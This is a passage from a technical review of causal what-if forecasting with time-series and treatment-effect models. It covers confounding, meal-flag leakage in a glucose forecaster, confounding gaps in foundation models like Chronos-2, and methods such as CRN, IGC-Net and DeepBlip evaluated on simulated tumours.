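G = −5E + e

E and N are independent normal variables, each with mean zero and variance 0.5, e is unrelated noise, and G is the change in glucose. Heart rate has no effect on glucose in this system. On average, half of any deviation in heart rate comes from exercise, so E[G | H] = −2.5H. Raising the heart rate input by two standard deviations therefore changes the forecast by −5.0, the same figure that SSM-CGM produced. The association alone could produce that whole figure. This does not show that SSM-CGM's figure is spurious, because the model also receives step counts, which should capture some of the exercise.

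Medication is a confounder that the history cannot fully account for. AI-READI has no records of when participants took insulin or other drugs, although 90 of them were on insulin. Insulin lowers glucose, and a sharp fall in glucose triggers adrenaline, which speeds up the heart. Isaac and colleagues acknowledge the missing records and suspect that they explain the larger forecast errors for people on insulin.

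### The condition as written

Under the heading of sequential ignorability, the paper states a condition that is not sequential. With Y for the glucose readings over the next h steps and H_t for the history at the time of the forecast, it says

Y(a) ⊥ (A_{t+1}, …, A_{t+h}) | H_t

The whole hour of heart rate has to be independent of the potential glucose readings, given only what was on record at the start. In the same notation, the sequential condition is

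Y(a) ⊥ A_s | H_{s−1}

Here H_{s−1} includes the glucose readings and treatments up to the previous step, so heart rate may respond to recent glucose.

If glucose is the only new information recorded between steps, the condition for the whole plan implies the sequential one. When the entire plan is independent of the entire potential trajectory, each step of the plan is independent of the rest of the trajectory given the earlier parts of both. By consistency, the earlier potential readings equal the recorded ones. The sequential condition does not imply the condition for the whole plan, so the paper's condition is stronger.

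The stronger condition is also the one that SSM-CGM needs, because the model conditions on the whole plan in a single pass:

P(Y | H_t, A = a) = P(Y(a) | H_t, A = a) = P(Y(a) | H_t)

The first step uses consistency, and the second uses the condition for the whole plan. If only the sequential condition holds, the second step is invalid and the analyst has to use the g-formula. Isaac and colleagues call their single pass "equivalent in principle" to the g-formula. This is correct under the condition they wrote down but not under the one they named.

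The stronger condition is unlikely to hold for people who watch their glucose. Suppose a group goes for a brisk walk. After half an hour, half of them have a reading of 80 and half have 120. Nine in ten of those at 80 stop and eat, while nine in ten of those at 120 keep going. Another half hour of walking lowers glucose by 10. Those who walked for the full hour average

0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 70 = 106

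If everyone walked for the full hour, average glucose would be 90. The sequential condition holds because the decision to stop depends only on recorded glucose, and the g-formula gives 90. A single pass gives 106. This overestimate is dangerous because it hides the walkers whose glucose would fall to 70, about the level at which doctors diagnose low blood sugar.

### Support by time of day

Isaac and colleagues checked positivity against the data, which many studies do not do. They plotted how often raised values occurred at each time of day. A heart rate of 107 was most common between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and a respiration rate of 21 breaths a minute was most common between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. They also found episodes of raised values lasting 30 to 60 minutes, and excluded implausible cases such as a very high heart rate during sleep.

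However, their formula requires a positive probability given the full history H_t, and the check used only the time of day. If 5% of afternoon readings are high, the rate could be 10% for an active half of the participants and zero for a half who hardly move. The chart would look the same if everyone had a 5% chance. In the uneven case, the what-if for the inactive half would be an extrapolation from other people.

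The check also looked at each signal separately. But the model receives all the watch's signals for the coming hour, so it needs examples of a raised heart rate together with the steps, calories and respiration that the what-if leaves unchanged. An hour at 107 beats a minute with no steps may be rare even in mid-afternoon. The paper describes all three assumptions as formally untestable from observational data, but two million readings would have allowed a finer check of positivity.

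### Meal flags made from glucose

AI-READI has no record of meals, so Isaac and colleagues trained a meal detector on CGMacros, a smaller data set in which 45 adults wore glucose sensors and logged what they ate. The detector takes six hours of glucose readings and no other data, and estimates the probability that a meal occurred at each reading. It found 80% of the meals in the validation data, and 72% of the meals it reported were real. The researchers then ran it on the AI-READI glucose data and gave the forecaster the resulting flags, both for the past and for the hour ahead.

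This leaks the outcome into the input. The detector slides its six-hour window along the series one reading at a time, and whether it flags a given moment depends on a vote among all the windows that cover it. Each of those windows contains the glucose reading at that moment, and in the hour ahead, those readings are the values the forecaster is supposed to predict.

The leak extends beyond that single reading. The detector's recurrent layers process each window in both directions, so a probability early in the window can depend on glucose later in it. The test hour is the last twelve readings of each person's data. One window covers the whole hour, so every flag in that hour can depend on all twelve values to be forecast. The description of the procedure includes no step that withholds them.

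A yes-or-no meal flag cannot give the forecaster exact glucose values, but it does indicate that the sensor is about to show the kind of rise that follows a meal. The high ranking of meal flags may therefore reflect this information about future readings as well as the effect of eating. The comparison with the Temporal Fusion Transformer is less affected because both models received the same flags.

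The leak also affects the what-ifs for other inputs. Because the flag is an effect of the outcome, holding it fixed means comparing hours whose outcomes are partly alike. Suppose glucose is G = bX + e and the model also receives a score M = G + v, where e and v are independent noise with equal variance. The model's coefficient on X is then b/2, half the true effect. So the leak may have pulled the −5.0 for heart rate towards zero, while confounding by exercise would have made it more negative, and the net error is unknown.

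### The researchers' verdict and a second model

In an appendix on limitations, Isaac and colleagues write that the selection weights and temporal attributions "remain associational rather than causal". The what-ifs depend on assumptions that observational data cannot fully validate, so the researchers advise treating both kinds of output as "hypothesis-generating rather than definitive". The abstract describes the what-ifs less cautiously, as simulating how planned changes in physiological signals affect glucose.

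*SSMCGM-Stream* (Isaac and Patel, 2026) presents a successor that avoids several of these problems. Its data come from 497 people with type 1 diabetes and include records of meals, insulin and exercise, so it needs no meal detector. For what they call "leakage-free" benchmarking, the researchers hid all planned actions in the forecast period and supplied only calendar information. The new model's error was then 14.40 mg/dL at one hour and 27.05 at three hours, compared with 14.24 and 26.90 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. The earlier advantage in accuracy was gone, though the new model needed far less computation to train and run.

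It is hard to tell how much of the first model's accuracy came from its future inputs, because the patients and the model both changed. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's improvement over repeating the last glucose reading is a rough guide. In a preliminary comparison on the AI-READI data, with future inputs, it reduced the one-hour error by 41%, from 12.30 to 7.27. On the type 1 data, without future inputs, it reduced the error by 22%, from 18.23 to 14.24. Part of the difference may be that glucose is harder to predict in type 1 diabetes.

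The successor's what-if scenarios are also more realistic. For exercise, Isaac and Patel entered heart rate and step profiles recorded during named activities, so the two signals change together. Running lowered the forecast by about 10 mg/dL, while yoga left it roughly unchanged. Isaac and Patel also limited the scenarios to meals, doses and exercise intensities within the range of the data.

The insulin forecasts show a problem these improvements leave unsolved. Insulin lowers glucose, but in the what-if forecasts a dose first raised it and lowered it only later. Isaac and Patel warn against reading this pattern as causal, because people usually inject insulin around meals and only about a third of correction doses occurred in isolation. Food probably caused the early rise. Anyone with diabetes would recognise this mistake, but the right sign for a faster respiration rate is much less obvious,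 so a similar error in the first model's +1.2 could easily go unnoticed.

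## How forecasting models answer what-if questions in experiments

A shop manager who asks a forecasting model what a deeper discount would do cannot check the answer against established knowledge, as Isaac and Patel could with insulin. Researchers have therefore begun to test what-if forecasts on systems where they know the true effects, either because they wrote the equations or could set the controls at random.

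Most of these tests concern time-series foundation models, which are trained once on a large collection of series and then forecast new series without further training. Several current models accept inputs whose future values are known, called future covariates, so a user can enter a price plan and get a forecast within seconds.

### Two forecasts from one history

Suppose the manager gives Chronos-2 the past sales and discounts for crackers, together with a planned discount for each coming week. As *Chronos-2* describes it, the model handles these in four steps:

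1. It rescales each series using its historical values and cuts it into short segments.
2. It fills unknown future values, such as future sales, with zeros and marks them as unknown. The planned discounts stay in place.
3. Its layers alternate between attention over time within each series and attention across the series at the same time. The second kind is how a planned discount can affect the sales forecast.
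4. It outputs quantiles for all future weeks at once.

The model's parameters do not change, so any relation it uses between discounts and sales has to come from the history the manager supplied. This is called in-context learning. Amazon's researchers taught the model to do this with synthetic data, generating random series and mixing them, sometimes at the same time step and sometimes with delays along randomly drawn causal graphs. The training objective was still to forecast what came next. Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026) observe in *DoTime* that neither this training data nor that of comparable models includes interventions.

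To answer a what-if question, a manager can compare two forecasts that use different discounts. The season, the trend and any error common to both cancel, so the difference looks like the effect of the discount. But the model treats a planned discount exactly like a recorded one, so any confounding in the records carries over to the answer.

### The confounding gap

Bai tested four models on a simulated system with a known effect. The models were Chronos-2, TiRex-2 (a recurrent network), TabPFN-TS (which treats each time step as a row in a table) and TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-2.5 fits a linear regression on the extra inputs and uses the network to forecast the remainder. Bai fixed the design and the rules for classifying the results before running any of the models.

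In shop terms, let Z be demand, X the depth of the discount and Y sales. The system is

Z_t = 0.6 Z_{t−1} + noise

X_t = 0.5 X_{t−1} + αZ_{t−1} + noise

Y_t = 0.5 Y_{t−1} + βX_t + γZ_{t−1} + noise

Here β is the effect of the discount on the same week's sales, α is the shop's response to demand, and γ is the effect of demand on sales. Bai set β to 1 in the main experiment. When α and γ are both above zero, demand is a confounder.

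Each model received 512 steps of history and two future paths for X, one a standard deviation higher than the other. The model's implied effect is the change in the first forecast step divided by the change in X. Bai calculated this effect from a history with α above zero and again from a randomised history with α = 0, and called the difference the confounding gap. A model that recovers the true effect gives 1 in both cases, so its gap is zero. But a zero gap alone does not show that a model recovers the true effect. TimesFM-2.5 without its regression layer also had a gap of zero, because its forecast did not respond to X at all.

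The model received no values of Z in the first version of the experiment, only past values in the second, and both past and future values in the third. For comparison, Bai calculated the gap for an ordinary least-squares regression fitted to the same history.

In the version with past values, a regression with correct coefficients can still give a wrong answer to a what-if question. Suppose α = γ = 1. The regression learns that the discount and demand each have an effect of 1. Forecasting also requires next week's demand, which is not supplied, so the reference regression predicts it from the planned discount. In this system, the covariance of Z_{t−1} and X_t is 2.23 and the variance of X is 5.20, so each extra unit of discount raises predicted demand by 2.23/5.20 = 0.43. The implied effect of the discount is therefore 1.43 instead of 1, even though a deeper discount cannot change actual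 demand.

### Gaps as large as a regression's, or larger

Bai varied α and γ and compared each model's gap with the regression's. In the table, a slope of 1 means a model's gap grew as fast as the regression's. The last column gives the share of the gap that remained after the model received future values of the confounder, when the correct gap is zero.

| Model | Slope, confounder hidden | Slope, past values only | Gap left with future values |
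|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | not applicable | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 with regression | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% |

TabPFN-TS discards inputs whose future is unknown, so it has no result in the third column. Its gap matched the regression's, and the other three models had larger gaps. Bai traces the excess to last week's sales, which a simpler regression of sales on the discount alone omits. Discounts persist from week to week, so the simpler regression's estimate for the current discount also includes the influence of earlier sales and the demand behind them. Relative to this regression, the three models have slopes between 0.94 and 1.17. The preregistered rules did not cover slopes above 1.4, and Bai reports the verdict on those results as "unclassified".

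Past values of the confounder made almost no difference to Chronos-2's average gap, which was 0.77 without them and 0.73 with them. Longer histories did not remove the gap either. With 2,048 steps and the confounder hidden, it averaged 0.98 over a smaller set of strongly confounded cases.

Bai also set β to zero, so that X had no effect on Y. After a randomised history, all four models correctly showed an effect of about zero. After a confounded history, they showed these:

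| Model | Past values of the confounder | Future values too |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with regression | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The first column shows errors that any method is prone to when it lacks the confounder's future values. The second shows avoidable errors, since least squares gets the right answer from the same inputs.

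### Effects that the inputs identify

To separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones, Bai built pairs of systems like the stadium shop and the gift shop, whose records of price and sales were statistically identical. One such pair, with Z of variance 1 and no carry-over between weeks, is

X = Z + u, with Y = X + Z + 2.5e in the first system and Y = 3Z + 1.5e in the second

where u and e are independent noise with variance 1. In both systems X has variance 2, Y has variance 11.25 and their covariance is 3. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 1 in the first system and does nothing in the second.

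When Z was hidden, the right response was to give the same answer for both members of a pair. When the models received Z, including its future values, the effect was identifiable. Least squares recovered 100% of the difference between the two effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 recovered 34%.

The two models' internal activations contained more of the relevant information than their forecasts used. Bai tested this with linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a network's activations. A probe on Chronos-2's activations correctly classified histories as randomised or confounded 96% of the time. Another predicted the true effect with an R² of 0.80 for randomised histories and 0.71 for confounded ones. The figures for TiRex-2 were 94%, 0.90 and 0.86.

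Bai concludes that both models represent the effect but do not use it, which is a slightly stronger claim than the evidence supports. Probes on ordinary least-squares statistics of the same histories scored almost perfectly, so the effect can be recovered from the raw input. The activations preserve much of that information, but a successful probe does not prove that the network computes the effect at any stage.

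### Responses that are too small

The forecasts responded too strongly under simulated confounding but too weakly on real machines. Bai used recordings from two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose controls followed random walks. Because the controls varied at random, a regression on all the data identifies the true effect. Within any short stretch, however, two random walks often drift together by chance, which has the same consequences as confounding.

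In the wind tunnel, X was the load on the intake fan, Z the load on the exhaust fan and Y the air pressure. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 gave responses of 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect, which hardly varied with the accidental confounding. When the two fans swapped roles, the responses were 0.4 to 0.8 times the true effect. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2's responses were 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect.

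A model that responds too weakly can still have the smaller error. When the exhaust fan's future load was unknown, least squares estimated about the right size of effect on average (0.79 of the true effect), but its typical error for each stretch was 34.8, against a true effect of 16.4. Chronos-2's responses were too small but much less erratic, and its typical error was 11.3. When the future load was supplied, least squares had the lower typical error, at 7.9 against 10.5 for Chronos-2.

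*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) found weak responses in a more controlled setting. Won simulated engineering systems such as springs and delayed valves, drove each with a random input to avoid confounding, and then changed the future input. The true change in output was known exactly.

With their default settings, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS predicted almost no change because of how they attach extra inputs. TimesFM-2.5's regression relates the output at each step only to the input at the same step, so its what-if differences cannot include delayed effects. For example, it could not show customers buying less next week because they stocked up during this week's promotion. When Won added 32 delayed copies of the input, the size of TimesFM-2.5's response rose to between 0.81 and 1.08 times the true size, although its shape was still poor.

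Chronos-2 used earlier inputs, but its predicted changes were only 0.33 to 0.80 times their true size. More history helped only up to a point. For a simple oscillator, Chronos-2 had an error of 0.57 with 8,192 steps of history, on a scale where 1 is the error of predicting no change. A classical linear model fitted to 256 steps had an error of 0.02. Chronos-2 improved when the recorded output was noisier, and Won cut the oscillator error from 0.67 to 0.36 by adding noise to the history. This suggests that the clean histories were unlike the model's training data.

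Won and Bai measured different errors, and one record can contain both. In Bai's simulation, too, the responses of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 were mostly a little weak after randomised histories and too strong after confounded ones. The two errors can partly make each other harder to see. When the true effect was −1 and confounding pushed the other way, as in the stadium shop, Chronos-2 gave −0.80 after a randomised history and −0.42 after a confounded one. These responses differ by only 0.38, but the second is less than half of the true effect.

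### Training on randomised series

When X is randomised, ordinary forecasting training pushes a model towards X's causal effect, as in the stadium shop's lottery weeks. Bai used this to repair Chronos-2 by training it for another five to eight minutes on 3,000 simulated series in which X was randomised.

When every series used for retraining had a positive effect, the retrained model showed an effect of 0.24 where there was none, even after a randomised history. Including series with zero and negative effects removed this error. The best early recipe supplied the confounder's past in half the series and both its past and future in the other half. It reduced the gap by 78% and 82% in the two corresponding tests.

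But the model had become worse at forecasting. On 200 hourly series from a forecasting competition, its error rose by 47% on average and by 10% at the median. Won had found a similar loss in accuracy after training Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on simulated engineering systems. Chronos-2's responses recovered to between 0.83 and 0.96 of the true size, but its error on ordinary series rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

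Bai found that most of the average loss came from forgetting the original training data. Bai almost eliminated it by mixing in synthetic series of the kind used to train earlier Chronos models and by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Over three training runs, the final recipe reduced the gap by 52% and 61%, while forecast error rose by 1.4% on average and 2.9% in the median. This met the preregistered target of reducing the gap by at least 50% while raising error by at most 5%. The first ten recipes missed this target once Bai had corrected a bug in the calculation of the increase in error.

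The lighter recipe mostly makes Chronos-2 behave something like a regression. When the history was confounded and the model saw only past values of the confounder, its implied effect fell from 1.72 to 1.46. Least squares gives 1.42, and the true effect is 1. For an input with no effect, the implied effect fell from 0.47 to 0.41 with the lighter recipe and to 0.25 with the heavier one. Both recipes also reduced the share of the difference between matched pairs that the model recovered, from 75% to 61% with the lighter recipe and 48% with the heavier one. On the real machines, the model with the lighter recipe still responded too weakly in the wind tunnel and overshot by up to half in the light tunnel.

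Other attempts avoided retraining. Bai added examples of randomised series to the model's input, which made its response to randomised histories more accurate but did not change its response to confounded ones. A flag marking the path as an intervention did not help either.

Thumm and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They simulated systems with known causal graphs, including one in which the treatment has no effect and one whose effect cannot be identified. Chronos-2 predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 62% of 480 cases when it received the intervened value as a known-future input, and in 63% without that input. A network trained on simulated interventions was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a network of equal size trained only on observational data.

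The advantage of training on interventions was largest, at 78% against 63%, when the task was to adjust for recorded confounders in systems like those used in training. It disappeared on two sets of systems whose dynamics were absent from both networks' training data. The network trained on interventions also did no better overall than a rule that always predicts the past average. Interventional training seems to help when the training systems resemble the real one, but a shop cannot easily check whether they do.

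### Settings the history does not contain

Even without confounding, a model could fail when a user asks about a discount the shop has never tried. Ashok and colleagues test this with 37,665 forecasting tasks built on simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. They impose known relations between the inputs and the target, so they can calculate the right answer for any setting.

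Each history contains one or more events in which some inputs move to new values and the target responds. The model then forecasts another event. In a replay task, this event repeats a past one. In a novel task, it goes beyond anything in the history, often far beyond. For example, one input's highest recorded setting was eight times its normal value, and its new setting is 13 to 20 times normal.

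The table shows skill, the percentage by which a model reduces the error of a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Model | Type | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | language model | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | time-series foundation model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | decision trees | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | regression on the inputs | 49.0% | −6.7% |

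Skill ranged from 48% to 85% across all models on replay tasks and from −7% to 50% on novel ones. More past events improved skill on novel tasks, from 6% to 35% for Chronos-2 and from 24% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.8. More inputs reduced it, from 75% with one input to 19% with five for Claude Opus 4.8. The number of inputs barely affected skill on replay tasks.

Part of that fall may occur because the effect of each input is hard to identify. The inputs that change in an event all push the target in the same direction, so a history with few events reveals their joint effect but little about their separate effects. That is enough to forecast a combination of inputs that has occurred before, but not a new one. Ashok and colleagues deliberately include tasks with new combinations because real planners face them.

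These scores do not measure how well a model handles confounding, because the benchmark sets the inputs independently of anything else that affects the target. Ashok and colleagues leave confounded and misleading inputs to future work. A model could therefore score well on all their tasks and still give the wrong sign for the effect of the stadium shop's price.

Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) ran six models on *CovNovBench*, a benchmark that does include confounding and contains 88,476 series on simulated tumours, German rivers and intensive-care patients. In 52 of 54 comparisons, error was higher for treatments outside the range of each series' history than for treatments within it. In the tumour data, it was 24 to 57 times higher when the history contained no treatment at all, and so no information about the treatment's effect. The benchmark's scaling probably exaggerates this increase,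 because it divides errors by the typical change from one step to the next, which is small for an untreated tumour.

Pan and colleagues compare these forecasts with what happened and do not interpret them as estimates of an intervention's effect. The meaning of this comparison depends on the data. In the tumour simulation, the outcomes follow from a treatment plan the researchers specified. In the river data, the "treatment" is the flow upstream, and rain again confounds its relationship with the flow downstream. Chronos-2 had the best scores there, but this does not show that its response to the upstream flow is that flow's effect.

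### Importance scores from the same models

An occlusion score, like a what-if forecast, compares a model's outputs for two inputs, so the results of these experiments also apply to attributions. When X had no effect on Y, a score faithful to Chronos-2 would still be 0.47 for each unit of change in X. In the wind tunnel, a score for the intake fan that was faithful to the model would show as little as a fifth of the fan's real influence.

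The score for one input can also depend on which other inputs the model receives. In Bai's simulation, the true effect of X was always 1. TiRex-2's response to X after a randomised history was 0.97 when the model had only past values of the confounder. When it also received future values, the response fell to 0.63, and to 0.09 when the confounder was strong. An analyst who added a good demand forecast to the inputs might therefore see the importance of price fall sharply and conclude that customers no longer respond to price.

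A model can forecast accurately and still get the direction of a causal effect wrong. On the identification tests that Thumm and colleagues published, Bai found that Chronos-2 predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method, except one given the true answers and Bai's own retrained versions. But it got the direction of the effect right only 68% of the time, compared with 77% for a plain regression with no adjustment.

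To measure the confounding gap on their own data, a user needs some periods with confounding and some without. Bai tried it on records from an electricity transformer, using load to forecast oil temperature. The degree of confounding hardly varied over the record, so the gap was close to zero for every model and therefore uninformative. Least squares gave a negative effect of load and Chronos-2 a positive one. Bai concludes that validating the what-if forecasts on that data set as causal effects would require running an experiment or testing the model on simulated data.

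## Sequence models built to estimate treatment effects

Retraining Chronos-2 on randomised series was an attempt to repair a general forecaster after the fact. Researchers who work with medical records have instead built networks for causal questions from the start. These networks assume consistency, sequential ignorability and positivity, and they estimate

E[Y(a) | H]

which is the average outcome under a treatment plan a for patients with recorded history H. A one-pass forecast generally misses this quantity when the plan has several treatments because, as Garriga and colleagues point out, some of the records that need adjusting for do not exist yet. The networks differ mainly in how they handle those missing records.

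### Weighting, balancing and simulating

In 2018, Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar, in *Forecasting Treatment Responses Over Time Using Recurrent Marginal Structural Networks*, combined recurrent networks with inverse-probability weighting. Bryan Lim, the first author, later led the work on the Temporal Fusion Transformer. Their motivating example is asthma rescue drugs, which quickly improve lung function. Doctors mostly prescribe them to patients whose lung function is poor, so a naive analysis finds that the drugs make it worse. They train the network in three steps:

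1. Propensity networks estimate the probability of each treatment, once from earlier treatments alone and once from the full record. The ratio of the two is a stabilised weight.
2. An encoder learns to forecast the next outcome from the patient's history, with each squared error multiplied by its weight.
3. A decoder starts from the encoder's memory, receives only the planned treatments, and learns to forecast later outcomes, again with weighted errors.

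In the hypothetical HIV trial with 32,000 patients, stabilised weights give the same correct average of 60 as the plain weights. Among patients treated in the first month, the weight for a second treatment is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if the CD4 count is high and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if it is low. The 3,200 high-count patients and 6,400 low-count patients treated in both months therefore count as 4,800 per group. The decoder still forecasts in one pass, but it learns from this reweighted population.

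Because weights become unstable over long plans, Bica, Alaa and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that avoids them in *Estimating counterfactual treatment outcomes over time through adversarially balanced representations*. Their counterfactual recurrent network (CRN) compresses the history into a vector called a representation. One part of the network uses the representation to predict the next outcome, and another uses it to predict the next treatment. Training improves the outcome prediction while changing the representation so that the treatment is harder to predict. If this succeeds completely, the representation is balanced, meaning that it has the same distribution in every treatment group. Bica and colleagues wrote that this removes the bias from time-varying confounders. *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022) describes a transformer with the same two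 aims, whose training pushes the predicted treatment probabilities towards being equal.

*G-Net* (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) runs the g-formula's step-by-step simulation with a neural network that predicts the distribution of the next test results. Because each simulated patient has test results, the method can also evaluate a rule such as "treat only if the count is low". Li, Shahn and colleagues tested it on data from CVSim, a mechanistic simulator of the heart and blood vessels.

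### What balancing discards

A perfectly balanced representation can create the bias it is meant to remove. Among patients in the HIV trial who received the drug in the first month, only the CD4 count predicts whether they receive it again, so a representation with no information about the second prescription cannot contain the count. Without the count, the second month's drug appears to lower the health score from 68 to 54.7. A plain network that kept the count would correctly find no effect.

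*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) formally establishes when a compressed or constrained representation loses so much information about the confounders that the treatment effect is no longer identifiable. It also proposes a way to estimate lower and upper bounds on the resulting bias.

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, removed the balancing part from both networks and compared the results on simulated tumours. The table gives the error five steps ahead at three strengths of confounding.

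| Model | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer | 0.83 | 1.04 | 7.49 |
| Causal Transformer without balancing | 0.81 | 0.97 | 5.08 |
| CRN | 0.82 | 1.69 | 7.33 |
| CRN without balancing | 0.79 | 0.96 | 7.73 |
| Linear marginal structural model | 2.31 | 2.92 | 4.62 |

Under strong confounding, the results varied so much between the five training runs that the differences between versions of a network are uncertain. The safer conclusion is that balancing didn't help. The old linear model had the lowest error in that column, although its error was by far the highest in the other two.

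Huang and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the patients' original covariates from the Causal Transformer's representations. Under strong confounding, this failed for the balanced version and worked much better for the unbalanced one. The treatment groups also did not look noticeably more alike after balancing.

In *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024) separately argue that CRN and the Causal Transformer still estimate the one-pass quantity, so no amount of data would remove the error. This seems slightly too strong for CRN, because its decoder fills in part of the missing record with its own predicted outcomes. But the decoder does not forecast other test results, such as a CD4 count, and a single predicted value cannot replace the distribution that the g-formula averages over.

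Some researchers have kept balancing but tried to limit the information it loses. *CAETC* (Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney, 2026) requires that the network can reconstruct the current treatment, outcome and covariates from the representation. It also uses each planned treatment to rescale and shift the whole representation, rather than adding the treatment as one more input, which a long history vector could outweigh. EL Bouchattaoui's doctoral thesis, *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données longitudinales* (2025), also pairs balancing with a training objective that preserves information about the history.

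In both designs, balance conflicts with reconstruction, and training can only trade one off against the other. If the CD4 count can be recovered from the representation, so can the probability of the next prescription. Nguyen and colleagues call their representation "partially invertible", and their proof that training reaches balance covers only the balancing objective, without the reconstruction requirement.

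### Regression instead of balancing

IGC-Net, by Hess and colleagues, drops balancing and computes the g-formula by working backwards. For the plan of always treating in the HIV trial, one output layer first learns to predict the health score from the records up to the second prescription, giving 76 for high counts and 44 for low ones. The network then assigns each patient the score predicted under the planned second treatment. Another output layer uses these predictions as training targets and learns their average, 60, from only what was known in the first month. The network alternates between generating targets and learning from them. It does not need to simulate CD4 counts or divide by small probabilities. *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* (2026) builds on the same kind of calculation.

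DeepBlip, a network Ma and colleagues published in November 2025, estimates the effect of each treatment rather than the outcome of a whole plan. In the cracker shop example, the shop discounted in the second week of a fortnight after 90% of low-demand first weeks and 10% of high-demand ones, and the discount added 20 packets in either case.

1. The first network predicts the final outcome and each treatment from the record available just before that treatment. After a low-demand first week, it predicts sales of 78 packets and a 0.9 probability of a discount. After a high-demand one, it predicts 122 packets and 0.1.
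2. The method subtracts these predictions from what happened. In a low-demand fortnight with a discount, sales are 80, which is 2 above the prediction, and the discount is 1, which is 0.1 above. Without a discount, the differences are −18 and −0.9. The high-demand fortnights give 18 and 0.9 with a discount, and −2 and −0.1 without.
3. A second network receives the history at the time of the forecast and outputs one coefficient for each future treatment. Training fits the coefficients so that the differences in treatment account for the differences in outcome. In all four cases the ratio is 20, so the coefficient is 20.
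4. To compare plans a and b, the user adds up Σ_k ψ_k(H)(a_k − b_k), where ψ_k is the coefficient for step k.

When a plan has several treatments, estimating the effect of each one requires first subtracting the contributions of the later ones. Older methods therefore trained a separate model for each step, starting with the last. DeepBlip trains all the coefficients together by running its second network twice and holding one set of outputs fixed while adjusting the other.

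The sum in step 4 lets a doctor compare many plans without running the network again, but it also means that the modeled effect of one dose cannot depend on whether the patient received the previous dose, or on test results that arrive after the forecast. For example, the model cannot represent a drug that works only when taken two months in a row.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on hospital records with simulated outcomes. The table gives the error of the estimated effect for plans of different lengths. It uses the current name for IGC-Net, which Ma and colleagues called G-transformer.

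| Method | How it adjusts | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass network | starting history only | 0.89 | 1.42 | 3.11 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | weighting | 0.98 | 1.65 | 3.55 |
| CRN | balancing | 0.66 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| Causal Transformer | balancing | 0.64 | 1.18 | 1.98 |
| G-Net | simulation | 0.58 | 1.38 | 3.12 |
| IGC-Net | backward regression | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
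| DeepBlip | effect of each treatment | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

At ten steps, weighting and simulation did no better than the one-pass network because their estimates were too unstable, although both methods are correct in theory. The two balancing methods had lower errors despite estimating the wrong quantity. DeepBlip's advantage over IGC-Net was negligible at three steps and about a third at ten, but the results of individual training runs overlapped even at ten steps.

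In their own tests on similar data, Hess and colleagues found that IGC-Net reduced the error of the best competitor by up to 27%. When the number of training patients rose from 1,000 to 3,000, IGC-Net's error six steps ahead fell from 0.54 to 0.48, while the Causal Transformer's stayed at about 0.60. The Causal Transformer's result fits their theory, since more data would not remove a permanent bias. But G-Net's error didn't fall either, and G-Net adjusts correctly. Better evidence is that IGC-Net's transformer did clearly worse when they trained it directly on the recorded outcomes, without the backward regressions.

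### Simulated tumours and half-simulated patients

Nobody knows the true effect of a treatment plan on a real patient, so these comparisons rely on simulations. The usual one, which Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar adapted from a model of lung cancer, tracks the volume of a tumour from day to day. The tumour grows, and chemotherapy and radiotherapy shrink it. A doctor in the simulation gives each treatment with probability

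p = σ((γ/13)(D − 6.5))

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, D is the tumour's average diameter in centimetres over the last 15 days, and γ sets the strength of the confounding. With γ = 1, a patient with a 10 cm tumour receives the treatment 57% of the time and one with a 3 cm tumour 43%. With γ = 10, the figures are 94% and 6%.

Each simulated patient also has hidden characteristics that affect how fast the tumour grows and how well it responds. These characteristics can influence treatment only through the tumour's recorded diameter. The simulation is in effect a sequentially randomised trial, so sequential ignorability holds by construction. Consistency holds because a treatment is one term in an equation. Positivity holds formally, although large values of γ leave few untreated patients with large tumours.

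The other standard test uses real vital signs from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. Researchers simulate the treatments and outcomes, making treatment depend on the vital signs and earlier outcomes. The data are more realistic, but ignorability again holds because the researchers wrote the treatment rule.

A low error on these tests shows that a method can recover an effect when the record contains every reason for treatment, but real hospital records may leave some out. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the family's wishes as one example of an unrecorded reason. It also cites protocols that violate positivity, such as automatic dialysis when creatinine exceeds 3.0.

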